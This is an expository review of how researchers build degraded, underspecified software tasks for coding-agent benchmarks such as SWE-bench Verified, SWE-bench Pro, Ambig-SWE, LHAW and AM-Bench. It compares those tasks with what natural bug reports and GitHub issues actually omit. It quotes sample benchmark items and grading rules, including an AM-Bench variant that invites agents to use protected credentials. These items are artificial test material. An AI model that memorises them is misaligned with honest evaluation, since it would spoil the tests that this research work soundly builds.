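# Artificially degraded task specifications and naturally ambiguous software requests

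## Software requests, hidden tests and what can be missing from them

A coding agent is a program built around a large language model that can carry out a programming task from a written request by searching code, editing files and running commands. Researchers usually measure such agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically graded tasks. The requests in the best-known benchmarks are fairly complete, but everyday requests often aren't. To study how agents handle poor requests, researchers commonly take a clear task and remove or blur some of the information in it. The result is a degraded task, and the original text is its complete version. A natural request is an issue or prompt in its author's original words, written to get work done rather than to test an agent. Whether degraded tasks can stand in for natural requests depends a good deal on how the benchmarks work and what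 kind of text a request is.

### Issues and prompts

Most software projects keep their code in a repository, a collection of files with a full history of changes, and many host it on the website GitHub. An issue is a numbered post on a repository's page. People open issues to report bugs and request features, though the definition in GitHub's *About issues* also covers ideas and anything else a team might want to discuss.

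People who file an issue are writing for strangers, including other users with the same bug, perhaps a volunteer who picks the problem up a year later, and the maintainers, who decide which changes go into the project. These readers can't see the writer's computer, so a careful bug report lists version numbers and the steps that trigger the failure. When something is missing, somebody asks for it in the comments. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) observe in *SWE-Bench Pro* that solving an issue typically takes extended communication among users, contributors and maintainers, often with screenshots and links.

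A prompt to a coding agent has one reader, which has the repository open, can run the code and answers quickly, so the user can leave out a lot and correct the result on the next turn. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to public logging. These developers were early adopters and may not resemble other users. Sessions typically ran over several turns. Users pushed back against the agent's work in 45.7% of turns and interrupted it in another 4.5%, while the agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. Information missing from the first prompt therefore often arrives later, as a correction.

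In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the kinds of information in 718 opening requests from the SWE-chat data. In 88% of the requests, the developer stated only the problem (which bug to fix or which feature to add), sometimes with stray context such as a link. The same was true of 7% of the issue texts in two standard benchmarks.

The two forms overlap. A developer can now assign an issue to GitHub's Copilot agent, and GitHub advises developers to think of such an issue as a prompt.

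### How an issue becomes a graded task

Much of the research on unclear requests builds on SWE-bench. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests from twelve popular Python projects. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which the maintainers review and merge if they accept it. The researchers kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue (they searched for phrases such as "fixes #24") and also changed the project's test files. A test is a short program that runs part of the software and checks the result.

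They then split each pull request in two. The changes to test files became the task's tests, and the remaining changes, which researchers call the gold patch, became the reference solution. Finally, they ran the tests before and after applying the gold patch and kept only candidates where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

An agent working on one of these tasks receives the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix, but not the gold patch or the tests. When it has finished, a grading program applies its change and runs two groups of hidden tests, with no human judging the result. Fail-to-pass tests failed on the old code and should now pass, which is the evidence that the agent fixed the issue. Pass-to-pass tests passed on the old code and should still pass, which is the evidence that the agent broke nothing else. The agent gets credit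 for a task only if every test in both groups passes, and its resolution rate is the share of tasks for which it gets credit.

In their appendix, Jimenez and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how they handled the comments under an issue. In one passage, the task text includes comments older than the fix. In another, it includes only titles and opening posts, and early comments go into a separate field of hints that their experiments did not use. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, describe the agent's input as title and body alone. On that account, the agent sees only the start of the discussion, although the tests come from the end of it.

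The final fix can include details that were not in the original request. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a case from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function accepted a setting called `copy` but ignored it, and asked whether there was a reason. The hidden test passes only if the function issues a deprecation warning (a notice that a feature is due to be removed) in the exact words the maintainers chose while discussing the fix. An agent could not infer that wording from the issue.

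OpenAI's remedy was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 of the original tasks chosen after professional developers had screened out unclear issues and unfair tests. Brand and Denain point out that the selection favors clearly worded issues with one well-defined solution, unlike most engineering work. Of the tasks, 87% are bug fixes and nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django. But clear wording is useful for making degraded tasks, which requires a complete specification to start from.

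Even the screened set contains faulty tasks. Brand and Denain put their share at 5% to 10%, which was too low, judging by OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company's reviewers examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or about a sixth of the whole benchmark even if the other 362 tasks have no flaws. In one flawed task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. Jimenez and colleagues had meant to exclude tasks whose tests call functions that the fix itself introduced, but they missed this one. In another, the original fix had resolved three separate issues in SymPy, a mathematics library. The task text includes only one of these issues, but the tests cover all three.

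SWE-bench Pro, from the company Scale AI, has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. The tasks require changes averaging 107 lines, compared with 33 in the original SWE-bench. Deng and colleagues dealt with unclear issues by rewriting the request for every task, so an agent working on the benchmark does not read a natural request. Annotators wrote a problem statement in the style of an issue, using the original issue, the pull request and the developers' notes on the change. They added a list of requirements, written with the hidden tests in view, and where necessary an "interface" listing the names of functions that the tests call.

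The rewriting did not fix the tests either. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 but has since withdrawn the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark, had a language model check agents' changes on 30 randomly chosen tasks and concluded that the tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, VentureBeat reported. These figures deserve some caution because they come from a competitor and cover only 30 tasks, but they are consistent with OpenAI's audit.

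### Underspecified and ambiguous

A software request is underspecified when it lacks information needed to know what would count as a correct result. For example, if a website limits how many files its members can download, someone might write to the developer, "The download limit is wrong, please fix it." This could mean that the limit is too high, too low, or applied to the wrong people.

An ambiguous request is one that people can reasonably read in more than one way. One example is "Limit each member to five downloads a day, and show the standard error page on the sixth attempt." The programmer has to decide when a day ends. It could end at midnight or 24 hours after the member's first download, and either choice gives a working feature. An ambiguous request may be long and detailed. This one would be just as ambiguous if the author added the file name, the text of the error page and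 three screenshots.

Researchers use "ambiguous" and "underspecified" more loosely. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) named their benchmark *Ambig-SWE*, but they define its subject as underspecificity, meaning that information an expert would need to produce a successful solution is missing. In its 2026 account of Verified, OpenAI treats multiple readings as a possible result of underspecified text, with tests that cover only one of them. The distinction is worth keeping because deleting text makes a request ambiguous only when the deleted words decided between two readings, and otherwise just leaves information missing.

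A requester is content with any change that does the job, but under a benchmark, a change is correct only if it passes the hidden tests. The issue behind `get_annotation` included a code example and described the desired output, so it was clear enough for a colleague to act on, but it did not specify everything the tests required.

### What the agent can look up

Many missing facts do no harm because the agent can find them elsewhere. If the request about downloads does not name the file that holds the limit, the agent can find it by searching. It can sometimes work out how to reproduce a failure by running the code. Normally only the requester can say what "a day" means, but even then the repository may help. If the same website already limits uploads and counts them from midnight, a sensible programmer will count downloads the same way.

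OpenAI's auditors built their review of SWE-bench Pro around this difference, giving their investigating agents access to each repository so they could separate ambiguity that nearby code and local conventions can settle from true underspecification. Vijayvargiya and colleagues similarly distinguish navigational information (which files to change) from informational details (the expected behavior, the nature of the error), and they regard navigational information as redundant because the codebase already contains it. GitHub advises that a Copilot task should ideally include both acceptance criteria and directions to the right files. It notes that the agent can often find the code without directions, but it doesn't say the same of acceptance criteria.

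Agents differ in how much missing information they can recover, and being told file locations seems to help weak agents much more than strong ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues let models question a simulated user, a language model playing the requester, and compared tasks where the model had obtained file locations with tasks where it had not. DeepSeek-V2, from 2024, resolved 13.2% of tasks with the locations and 4.6% without. For Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, the rates were 67.2% and 60.8%, and for Qwen 3 Coder, also from 2025, the rate was slightly lower with the locations. These gaps are only suggestive, because the models chose when to ask and the two groups of tasks may therefore differ in difficulty.

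The benchmark repositories are public and models have trained on them, so a model may already have learned a detail that a researcher deletes from a well-known issue. OpenAI describes a Django task whose tests need a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the issue's author never explicitly asked for. GPT-5.2 solved it, and its written reasoning included the detail that Django had introduced such a parameter around version 4.1. Developers working on private code can't rely on a model's training to fill in missing details this way.

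### Two questions, and why researchers want pairs

Does removing detail from a clear task create the same gaps found in natural requests? If not, does the difference change what a score means?

Whether degraded requests are realistic is a separate question from whether they distort benchmark scores. If researchers remove file names that real users nearly always give, the requests become unrealistic, but scores will hardly change if agents find the files in a minute anyway. If researchers instead remove the desired behavior, meaning what the software should do instead of what it does now, and real users usually include it, agents will look worse on the benchmark than they are in use. The effect of a distortion also depends on how the score is used. Lowering every agent's result by the same amount doesn't change which of two agents scores better, but it invalidates the score as an estimate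 of how often an agent will succeed.

To measure how much a piece of information helps, researchers want a paired comparison in which the same agent attempts the same task with and without it. Records of real work do not provide this. Kim and colleagues note that in benchmarks made from real coding sessions, the wording varies together with the task, the repository and the difficulty. If developers write one line for an easy repair and a page for a hard one, short prompts will have a higher success rate, but that would not show that detail does harm.

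Natural requests rarely come with a more complete version for comparison, because people write them once. Vijayvargiya and colleagues left the naturally underspecified SWE-bench issues out of their experiments because nobody had verified complete versions of them. Someone could write a complete version afterwards, but would have to guess what the requester wanted or infer it from the accepted fix. In a live session, the user's later corrections reveal some of what was missing, but by then the agent has already changed the code.

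So researchers create the pairs themselves. Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran agents on the original text of Verified issues, on shortened versions, and on the shortened versions with a simulated user available to answer questions. Kim and colleagues made 381 families of tasks. The variants within each family have the same gold patch and differ only in information and writing style.

Comparing a full specification with a degraded one holds both the task and the hidden tests fixed, and keeping the same tests can be a problem. Deng and colleagues ran agents on SWE-bench Pro with the full task text and then with the problem statement alone, without the requirements and the interface. The resolution rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4% for GPT-5 and from 22.7% to 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.1. These are clean paired comparisons with large drops, but Deng and colleagues attribute the drops to the tests, because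 agents with fewer constraints submit more varied solutions and only a narrow range of solutions will pass. A requester might have accepted some of the changes that failed. The resolution rate alone does not distinguish an agent that built the wrong thing from one that built the right thing but gave it a different name from the one used in the tests.

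## How researchers make a clear task unclear

Researchers' methods for degrading a task differ in whether a person or a language model edits it, what the editor must remove, and whether anyone checks afterwards that the removal makes a difference. These choices determine which gaps end up in a benchmark and how hard they are to overcome.

### Why degrade tasks at all

One reason is control. Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, describe their benchmark of clarifying questions as a "unit test" for communication, like the short tests programmers write for single functions. Its programming problems are tiny, so an agent can't fail by getting lost in a large codebase. Li and colleagues argue that nobody should trust an agent to ask about the architecture of a repository if it can't ask about the sort order of a list. That may be right, but an agent that asks good questions about lists may still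 do badly in a repository, where it first has to work out which missing facts it could look up.

Another is the paired comparison, which Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompts Go Wrong*, give as a reason for altering existing benchmarks.

Deleting text from a clear task also gives researchers an answer key. If an agent asks about the missing part, they know the correct reply, and they can tell when a question is about something else. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, compare each original with its rewritten version and list the missing facts, each with the reply a user should give.

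The datasets also differ in scale. Wu and Fard (2024) altered 762 problems by hand for *HumanEvalComm*, which took about 100 hours of editing and 30 hours of review, or about ten minutes per problem. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate 2,250, although human reviewers still had to discard or rewrite about 12% of them.

### Summarizing the issue

The simplest method is to have a language model summarize the request. Vijayvargiya and colleagues made Ambig-SWE by having GPT-4o summarize each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. In their prompt, they asked for a summary so abstract that "a code agent would not be able to solve the issue", though it would still understand the general problem. According to the body of the paper, they also told GPT-4o to preserve specific terminology, but the prompt printed in the appendix doesn't include that instruction.

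They used recall scores to measure the fraction of each issue that reappeared in its summary. ROUGE-1 recall counts single words, so a summary that repeats 36 of an issue's 200 words scores 0.18. The mean over all the summaries was 0.179. Entity recall counts named things, such as functions, files and products. Its mean was 0.085 and its median 0.030, so for half of the issues, no more than about 3% of the names reappeared in the summary.

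These scores show that the summaries leave out most of the original issue, but not that the tasks have become unsolvable. Any one-sentence summary of a long issue will have low recall, even if it keeps the one fact a programmer needs. For example, an issue with a page of code may contain dozens of names, only one of which matters.

In one of the issues, that name was `Header.fromstring`, a method in the astronomy library Astropy that reads a data file's header from a string. Python 3 treats text and raw bytes as different types, and the method accepted only text. GPT-4o's summary was that "a method fails with Python 3 byte input", unlike a counterpart that handles both text and binary modes. The summary still suggests that the method should accept bytes as its counterpart does, but it omits the method's name, so an agent would have to search a large library for something that fits the description.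 When Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 could question a simulated user, both asked which method it was and were told `Header.fromstring`. A real user with this bug would be unlikely to leave out the name, having just typed it.

The same prompt had a very different effect on an issue about `InheritDocstrings`, a piece of code that copies documentation from a parent class to its children. The summary nearly gives a diagnosis, since it includes the code's name, its failure on properties (methods that look like plain values), and the cause, which is a check that recognizes only functions. The prompt specifies how abstract a summary should be but not which facts to omit, so two summaries can leave out quite different facts, and a fall in the resolution rate doesn't show which missing fact caused it.

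Vijayvargiya and colleagues also gave the agents that worked from the complete issue SWE-bench's hints, which are the developers' comments on the issue, to widen the gap between the two conditions. The difference therefore reflects the loss of both the issue's details and the developers' comments.

### Removing chosen kinds of information

To find out which missing facts matter, researchers have to control which ones they remove. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) first listed the kinds of information that real issues lack. The professional developers who screened SWE-bench for OpenAI had scored each issue from 0 to 3 for underspecification and explained their scores. The researchers took 112 issues with a score of at least 2 and sorted the explanations into six categories: error information, expected behavior, implementation details, external references, steps to reproduce the problem,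 and version or environment. Two of them coded the first 30 issues separately before comparing results. They later applied the categories to 50 more issues and didn't need to add any.

GPT-5 then labeled which categories each of the 500 Verified issues contained. For each issue, the researchers drew three random subsets of its categories and had GPT-5 write one version without each subset, keeping everything else. One version might keep the error message and the steps that trigger it but drop the statement of what should happen instead. This gave 1,500 variants, and the researchers ran agents on 700 of them, each missing one to three categories.

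This is much more precise than a summary, but it still can't remove one category cleanly, because the categories overlap in practice. A stack trace (the list of function calls that led to a crash) is error information, but it also contains file names and sometimes a version number, and a reader can infer a good deal about the desired behavior from the crash itself. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig checked 50 of the rewrites by hand, or one in thirty, to see whether they omitted the right categories, preserved the others and remained plausible as GitHub issues.

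The categories are based on real gaps, but the variants don't reproduce how often each gap occurs. Version or environment details were missing from only 3% of the 112 issues, yet a random draw can remove them from any issue that includes them. Random removal makes sense for estimating how much each category matters, since rare gaps would otherwise hardly appear in the data. However, an average over all the variants does not represent the mix of requests people write.

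### Planting defects in small problems

Before any of this work on repositories, researchers were planting defects in single functions. HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python exercises. Each has a function name, a docstring (a description in words, usually followed by a few examples) and tests. In Wu and Fard's project, one software engineer rewrote the exercises and a second reviewed the changes. They borrowed three kinds of defect from requirements engineering, the study of how to specify software: ambiguity, incompleteness and inconsistency. They also combined them in pairs. One exercise, `incr_list`, shows what this looks like:

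| Version | Description | Example output for [1, 2, 3] |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Return list with elements incremented by 1 | [2, 3, 4] |
| Ambiguous | Return list with elements incremented by a number | [2, 3, 4] |
| Incomplete | Return list with elements incremented | none |
| Inconsistent | Return list with elements incremented by 1 | [3, 4, 5] |
| Ambiguous and inconsistent | Return list with elements incremented by a number | [3, 4, 5] |

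The ambiguous version isn't very ambiguous, because the example still shows that the number is 1. Wu and Fard found this to be a general problem. When they changed "sort the array descendingly" to "sort the array", a model could often infer the order from the examples and had no reason to ask. So they began adding something incorrect, as in "sort the array (descendingly or ascendingly)". For the incomplete versions, they made sure that nobody could write the correct code without asking.

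The edit in the last row instead produces a clear request for a different function. The description no longer gives a number, and the examples consistently add 2. A careful programmer would therefore write a function that adds 2, as requested, but the intended function still adds 1.

Larbi and colleagues automated the approach, using GPT-4 to write ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory versions of HumanEval and of MBPP, a set of 974 mostly easy Python problems. One MBPP problem is to compute the volume of a triangular prism. The incomplete version leaves out the word "triangular", and the ambiguous one describes the prism as a "three-sided form stretched across a distance", which is more obscure than ambiguous. Five reviewers, all researchers or students in AI for software engineering, judged 85% of the rewrites natural and found the intended defect in 93%. The team then edited the failures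 by hand until the reviewers accepted them all.

Li and colleagues took 150 problems from HumanEval and 600 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems, and had GPT-4o rewrite each in three ways. The first removes the goal, so a request for the sum of all even numbers in a list becomes "Write a function to process them." The second removes constraints, so "Find the shortest palindrome that starts with the given string" becomes a request for a palindrome "using the given string". The third replaces precise terms with vague ones, so "Sort the list of dictionaries by the 'id' key" becomes "Organize the list of items based on the 'id'." Only the third introduces ambiguity in the strict sense, since "organize" could mean sorting or grouping, while the first two leave the request underspecified.

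### Running agents to see whether the deletion matters

An editor may wrongly judge a fact to be essential, as the `incr_list` example shows. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests each deletion by running agents on the edited task. Its tasks come from SWE-bench Pro and from two benchmarks of other work, TheAgentCompany (jobs in a simulated software firm) and MCP-Atlas (jobs that use a variety of outside tools).

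A language model first splits each request into segments and labels each one as goal, constraint, input or context. It scores each segment 0, 0.5 or 1 for how critical it is, and again for how easily an agent could guess it. These scores give a priority:

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

A critical segment that an agent has no way to guess gets 1, and one that it might guess gets 0.5. The pipeline can delete a segment or swap it for a vague phrase such as "the file", but for the published tasks Pu and colleagues used deletion only, of one or two segments. They then ran agents several times on each variant and sorted the variants by how the runs ended:

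- **Outcome-critical:** no run succeeds.
- **Divergent:** at least one run succeeds, but the runs end in different states.
- **Benign:** every run succeeds, so the agent can evidently do without the missing segment.
- **New task:** every run fails in the same way, and a language model acting as judge finds that the agents correctly completed a different job.

The benchmark excludes variants in the last group. Removing the age range from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves a clear request for all users, so an agent that returns them all has made no mistake. Of the recipes here, only this one explicitly checks for the problem in the last row of the `incr_list` table.

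With only three runs per variant, the labels depend partly on chance. An agent that succeeds on a variant 30% of the time will fail all three runs about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), which would make the variant look outcome-critical.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts 48 tasks from two benchmarks of practical computer work, such as setting file permissions or scheduling meetings. Each task has a complete version and six variants, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the variants and the researchers reviewed them. In one task, the complete request is to count the lines in a file and submit the number. The ambiguous-goal version reads "Pick a suitable summary of the workspace input file", and the missing-goal version gives the file's location and some restrictions but leaves out what to do with the file.

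All seven versions are scored against the complete request, including any rules the agent never saw. In a scheduling task, the complete request forbids tools that expose protected profiles or credentials. The missing-constraint version drops the ban, tones down the warnings in the tools' descriptions and adds an instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opens the protected profile still fails the compliance check. In this example at least, the added instruction encourages the agent to break the rule that was removed. None of the 2,880 runs with missing constraints counted as a success.

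### The assumption of a complete version

All these methods assume that the original request was complete and that the missing information was deleted from it. Richter and Papadakis (2026) formalize this idea in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*. Let *d* be a task description and *I(d)* the set of programs that reasonable readings of it allow. The description is underspecified if *I(d)* contains several programs that behave differently. One of them, *P\**, is the program the requester wants. In their experiments, some of which reuse Larbi and colleagues' variants of MBPP, *P\** is whatever the original benchmark defines as correct. Removing words from *d* makes *I(d)* larger but does not change *P\**, so the original tests can still grade programs written for the new request.

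The scheme fails if *P\** is no longer in the set, as happens when the examples for `incr_list` all add 2. It also fails if the original task was incomplete to begin with. Richter and Papadakis list twelve MBPP problems that were ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory before anyone altered them. One of these problems is to find the maximum value in a list of mixed types. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but according to the tests the answer should be the largest integer.

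Li and colleagues' own analysis of "organize" includes a similar case. They credit one model for asking whether the order should be ascending or descending, and fault another for assuming ascending. But the original request, to sort by the "id" key, doesn't give an order either, and most programmers would also assume ascending if they were given that version.

Some requests have no *P\**. A person who writes "make the settings page less confusing" may have no particular design in mind and may only discover what they want when they see a first attempt. Researchers can't create such a request by deleting words from a specification, because every degraded task has an answer that somebody settled beforehand.

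### How selection builds in difficulty

Choosing task variants because agents fail on them overstates how often unclear tasks cause failure, much as collecting data only from stretches of road where cars had crashed would overstate the danger of ice. The LHAW figures show how much the results depend on which variants are chosen.

Pu and colleagues decided in advance that, of their 100 variants of MCP-Atlas tasks, 50 would be outcome-critical, 30 divergent and 20 benign. An agent that fails every outcome-critical variant and solves all the others scores 50%. If only 20 of the variants were outcome-critical, the same agent would score 80% without being any better at handling unclear requests. The five models Pu and colleagues tested solved between 39% and 47% of the variants when they couldn't ask questions, roughly what one would expect from the mix alone.

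The researchers also kept a task from MCP-Atlas or SWE-bench Pro only if each of three reference models had solved its complete version at least once in three attempts. This rule is sound, because if an agent can't do a task with full information, its failure on the degraded version isn't evidence about the effect of the missing part. But the rule also starts the comparison from a score close to 100%, which leaves room for a large drop. Some of the successes will have been lucky, so a repeat would score lower even if the text didn't change. On the complete versions of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, the three reference models have reported scores of 88%, 93% and 96%, where the selection rule would imply 100%. If these scores came from fresh runs, that would explain the difference.

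Pu and colleagues did not select only the hardest cases. Their pipeline produced 233 candidates from TheAgentCompany, of which 146 were outcome-critical, and the final 85 include only 40 of these. The selection suits their purpose, because testing whether agents ask when they need to requires tasks where asking matters. However, the drop in the score does not show how much unclear requests lower scores in general.

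Most of the other recipes also select for difficulty, through the instructions to the editor. Vijayvargiya and colleagues prompted for a summary that an agent can't solve. Wu and Fard required the same of their incomplete problems, and Li and colleagues told GPT-4o to remove the goal so that nobody could write the code correctly without asking what to do with the data. Huang and colleagues' drafting instructions even require checking tool names, descriptions and error messages to make sure the agent can't recover the missing information from them. Category removal is an exception, because the agent may still be able to find the information some other way. People who write requests to get work done may leave out a fact because they expect the agent to find it. A recipe that keeps only the damaging omissions discards such cases.

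## What goes missing from real bug reports and GitHub issues

Software engineers were studying incomplete requests long before anyone degraded a task for a coding agent, because poor bug reports wasted developers' time. They surveyed the people who write and read the reports, counted what the reports contained, and read the comments to see what developers had to ask for. Most of this work dates from 2007 to 2019, and much of it concerns Bugzilla and Jira, which are older than GitHub's issue tracker. The percentages may not hold for issues written today, but the reasons people leave things out have probably changed less.

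### What developers want and what reporters can supply

*What Makes a Good Bug Report?* (Zimmermann, Premraj and colleagues, 2010) surveyed developers and bug reporters from three open-source projects, Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla. The survey went to 872 developers who had each been assigned at least 50 bug reports to fix, and to 1,354 reporters who had each filed at least 25 but never been assigned one. Of the 466 people who responded, 156 were developers.

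Developers and reporters saw the same list of 16 items that a bug report can contain. Developers ticked the items they had used when fixing bugs, then up to three that had helped them most. Reporters ticked the items they had supplied, then up to three that were hardest to supply and up to three that they thought developers needed most. The researchers discarded inconsistent responses, such as those from developers who rated an item among the most helpful but hadn't ticked it as used, which left 130 developers and 215 reporters.

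An item's importance is the number of developers who put it among the three most helpful, divided by the number who had ever used it. An earlier report by Bettenburg, Weiß and colleagues (2007), also called *What Makes a Good Bug Report?*, gives the percentages from a first analysis of the same developers' answers. Steps to reproduce the bug scored 78%, stack traces 57%, test cases 53%, observed behavior 32%, desired behavior 19% and the version number 12%. The 2010 analysis has the same three items at the top.

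The scores also vary by project. Steps to reproduce scored 88% among Eclipse and Mozilla developers but 60% at Apache, where test cases scored slightly higher. The desired behavior scored 28% at Mozilla and only 5% at Eclipse. Zimmermann and colleagues warn against dismissing items with low scores, since a developer may still need them to understand a particular bug.

Reporters found test cases the hardest item to supply, and stack traces, code examples and steps to reproduce were also difficult. Only a few reporters had ever supplied a stack trace, a code example or a test case. The researchers compared developers' and reporters' answers using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. What developers considered important had a correlation of practically zero with what reporters supplied, but 0.839 with what reporters *thought* developers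 needed. These reporters knew what to send, so difficulty is a better explanation than ignorance for why they often didn't send it.

That conclusion may not extend to beginners, because everyone in the reporter group had filed at least 25 reports. One developer commented that many people "just don't understand what we're asking for". The survey also recorded whether reporters had *ever* supplied an item, so it doesn't measure how often reports lack that item.

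Incomplete information was by far the most common problem that developers said had delayed them. Mistakes in the steps to reproduce were at least as damaging when they occurred. Bettenburg and colleagues found that 82% of developers who had encountered such mistakes ranked them among the three worst causes of delay, compared with 77% for incomplete information. Reporters also make simpler mistakes. For example, they filed 205 Eclipse reports under Windows that were later moved to Linux. Deleting text from a correct issue doesn't produce errors of this kind.

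Some real reports are useless, such as an Eclipse bug report whose description reads "wqqwqw". But when developers rated 289 randomly chosen reports on a five-point scale, their most common ratings were "neutral" and "good", and they rarely gave the lowest.

### How often the text leaves something out

For *Detecting Missing Information in Bug Descriptions*, Chaparro, Lu and colleagues (2017) randomly sampled 2,912 bug reports from nine projects, leaving out feature requests. Two people read each report and marked whether it stated the observed behavior, the expected behavior and the steps to reproduce. They disagreed about something in 39% of the reports, and a third reader settled those cases.

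| Project | Tracker | Observed behavior | Desired behavior | Steps to reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker | GitHub | 93.5% | 33.6% | 61.6% |
| Eclipse | Bugzilla | 90.9% | 33.9% | 58.1% |
| Facebook | its own | 96.7% | 24.0% | 39.3% |
| Firefox | Bugzilla | 96.5% | 67.4% | 76.4% |
| Hibernate | Jira | 95.2% | 26.9% | 45.3% |
| Httpd | Bugzilla | 96.4% | 28.1% | 28.7% |
| LibreOffice | Bugzilla | 97.3% | 36.9% | 72.8% |
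| OpenMRS | Jira | 93.5% | 32.0% | 35.4% |
| WordPress for Android | GitHub | 78.5% | 32.1% | 44.2% |
| All | | 93.5% | 35.2% | 51.4% |

Nearly all the bug reports included a description of what went wrong, about half included steps to reproduce it, and about a third included the expected behavior. Only 22.1% included all three.

The readers counted only explicit statements in prose. They ignored code, logs and stack traces, and did not count desired behavior that they had to infer, although Chaparro and colleagues note that it is usually the opposite of the observed behavior. So the share of reports from which a programmer could tell what the reporter wanted must be well above 35%. The figure for observed behavior in the WordPress app is low because its reporters often posted a screenshot instead of a description. Steps to reproduce were the hardest to judge. Two readers agreed on them in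 only 76% of cases, mainly because a single sentence of the form "when I click on this, I get an error" may or may not be enough to reproduce the bug.

Firefox's reporting form explicitly asked for all three items, and Chaparro and colleagues credit it for the project's high figures. Even so, a third of Firefox reports did not state the desired behavior and nearly a quarter had no steps. LibreOffice reporters gave steps almost as often as Firefox reporters but stated the desired behavior only about half as often. If the form explains that difference, it helped most with the item that reporters otherwise tend to omit. Developers from more than a thousand open-source projects had signed a petition complaining that GitHub issues often lacked crucial information, such as reproduction steps, and asking GitHub for tools to prevent this.

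The gaps also tend to occur together. Some people write thorough reports, and others leave out several things at once. Based on the table, about 18% of reports would contain all three items if the items were independent within each project, but 22% did. The effect is modest, but removing each kind of information independently at random will not reproduce it.

### What developers had to ask for

A bug report can lack an item that nobody needs, so Karim, Ihara and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and predicting key features to support bug reporting*, looked at what developers requested after a report came in. They read 1,719 reports of fixed bugs from Apache's Java projects Camel, Derby and Wicket, and from Mozilla's Firefox browser and Thunderbird email program. They noted which of ten useful items the first post contained and which ones developers asked for in the comments.

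The average first post contained about four of the ten items, from 35% of them in Camel to 44% in Firefox. In Derby, Wicket and Firefox, developers most often asked for steps to reproduce; in Camel, for a test case; and in Thunderbird, for a stack trace. The other frequent requests were for code examples and the desired behavior. Chaparro and colleagues found the desired behavior missing most often, but it was not the most frequent request in any of the five projects, presumably because developers could usually infer it.

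Reports that prompted such requests took longer to fix in all five projects and received more comments from more people. In one case from Camel, the reporter described the failure and pasted a stack trace, but the developer couldn't reproduce the bug and asked for a test case. The reporter answered 77 days later. About a month earlier, another reporter had included test cases and the desired behavior in the original report of a similar bug, and the developer fixed it within a day. Some of the delay comes from the bugs themselves, since an awkward bug is harder to describe and also harder to fix, and would take longer even with a perfect report.

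Because Karim and colleagues chose only fixed bugs, they missed any report so poor that nobody could act on it. SWE-bench has the same bias because its issues, though natural requests, were all resolved. Some may have been resolved only because of an answer later in the thread. Davies and Roper, in an earlier study that Karim and colleagues cite, found that 12% of the useful items in bug reports arrived after the first post.

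### How OpenAI's annotators scored SWE-bench

In 2024, OpenAI had 93 developers with Python experience screen SWE-bench for issues so underspecified that testing an agent on them would be unfair. The developers first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labeled. They were not necessarily experts on the projects, but they had time to get to know the code.

Three annotators separately scored the issue in each of 1,699 randomly chosen tasks from 0 to 3, where 0 meant that the issue made clear what a successful solution required. OpenAI kept the most severe of the three scores. It treated 0 and 1 as minor and 2 and 3 as reasons to discard the task. By this rule, 38.3% of the issues, or about 650, were underspecified. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks in total because of underspecified issues, unfair tests or other faults.

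Keeping the most severe of the three annotators' scores raises the total a good deal. On average, each annotator flagged somewhere between about 13% of the issues, if no two ever flagged the same one, and 38.3%, if all three always agreed. For many of the flagged issues, at least one annotator may have thought the text was good enough. OpenAI says the filter was probably overzealous, and accepted this to get a clean benchmark. The 38.3% is therefore best read as the share of issues that at least one careful outsider found seriously unclear. A maintainer who had worked on the project for years would probably have found fewer of them unclear.

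An issue can be very short and still score 0. OpenAI published one such issue, from the mathematics library SymPy, as a good example. Its title describes a variable in the function `kernS` as "referenced before assignment", and its text contains only a few lines of code that trigger the error and the error itself. The issue doesn't need a version number or a statement of the desired behavior, and includes neither, because the function should plainly return the expression it was given instead of crashing. Under Chaparro and colleagues' rules, it would still count as lacking a desired behavior.

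### Six kinds of missing information

*Asking What Matters*, by Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, reports how often each of its six categories was missing from the 112 badly underspecified issues. An issue can lack several categories. Error information covers what is going wrong and the evidence for it, including descriptions of incorrect output. Implementation details are proposals for how to make the fix, and external references are links and the content they lead to.

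The paper is inconsistent about the two most important frequencies. In its table, 65% of the 112 issues lack error information and 33% lack the desired behavior, but in its text the desired behavior is the most common omission, at 65%.

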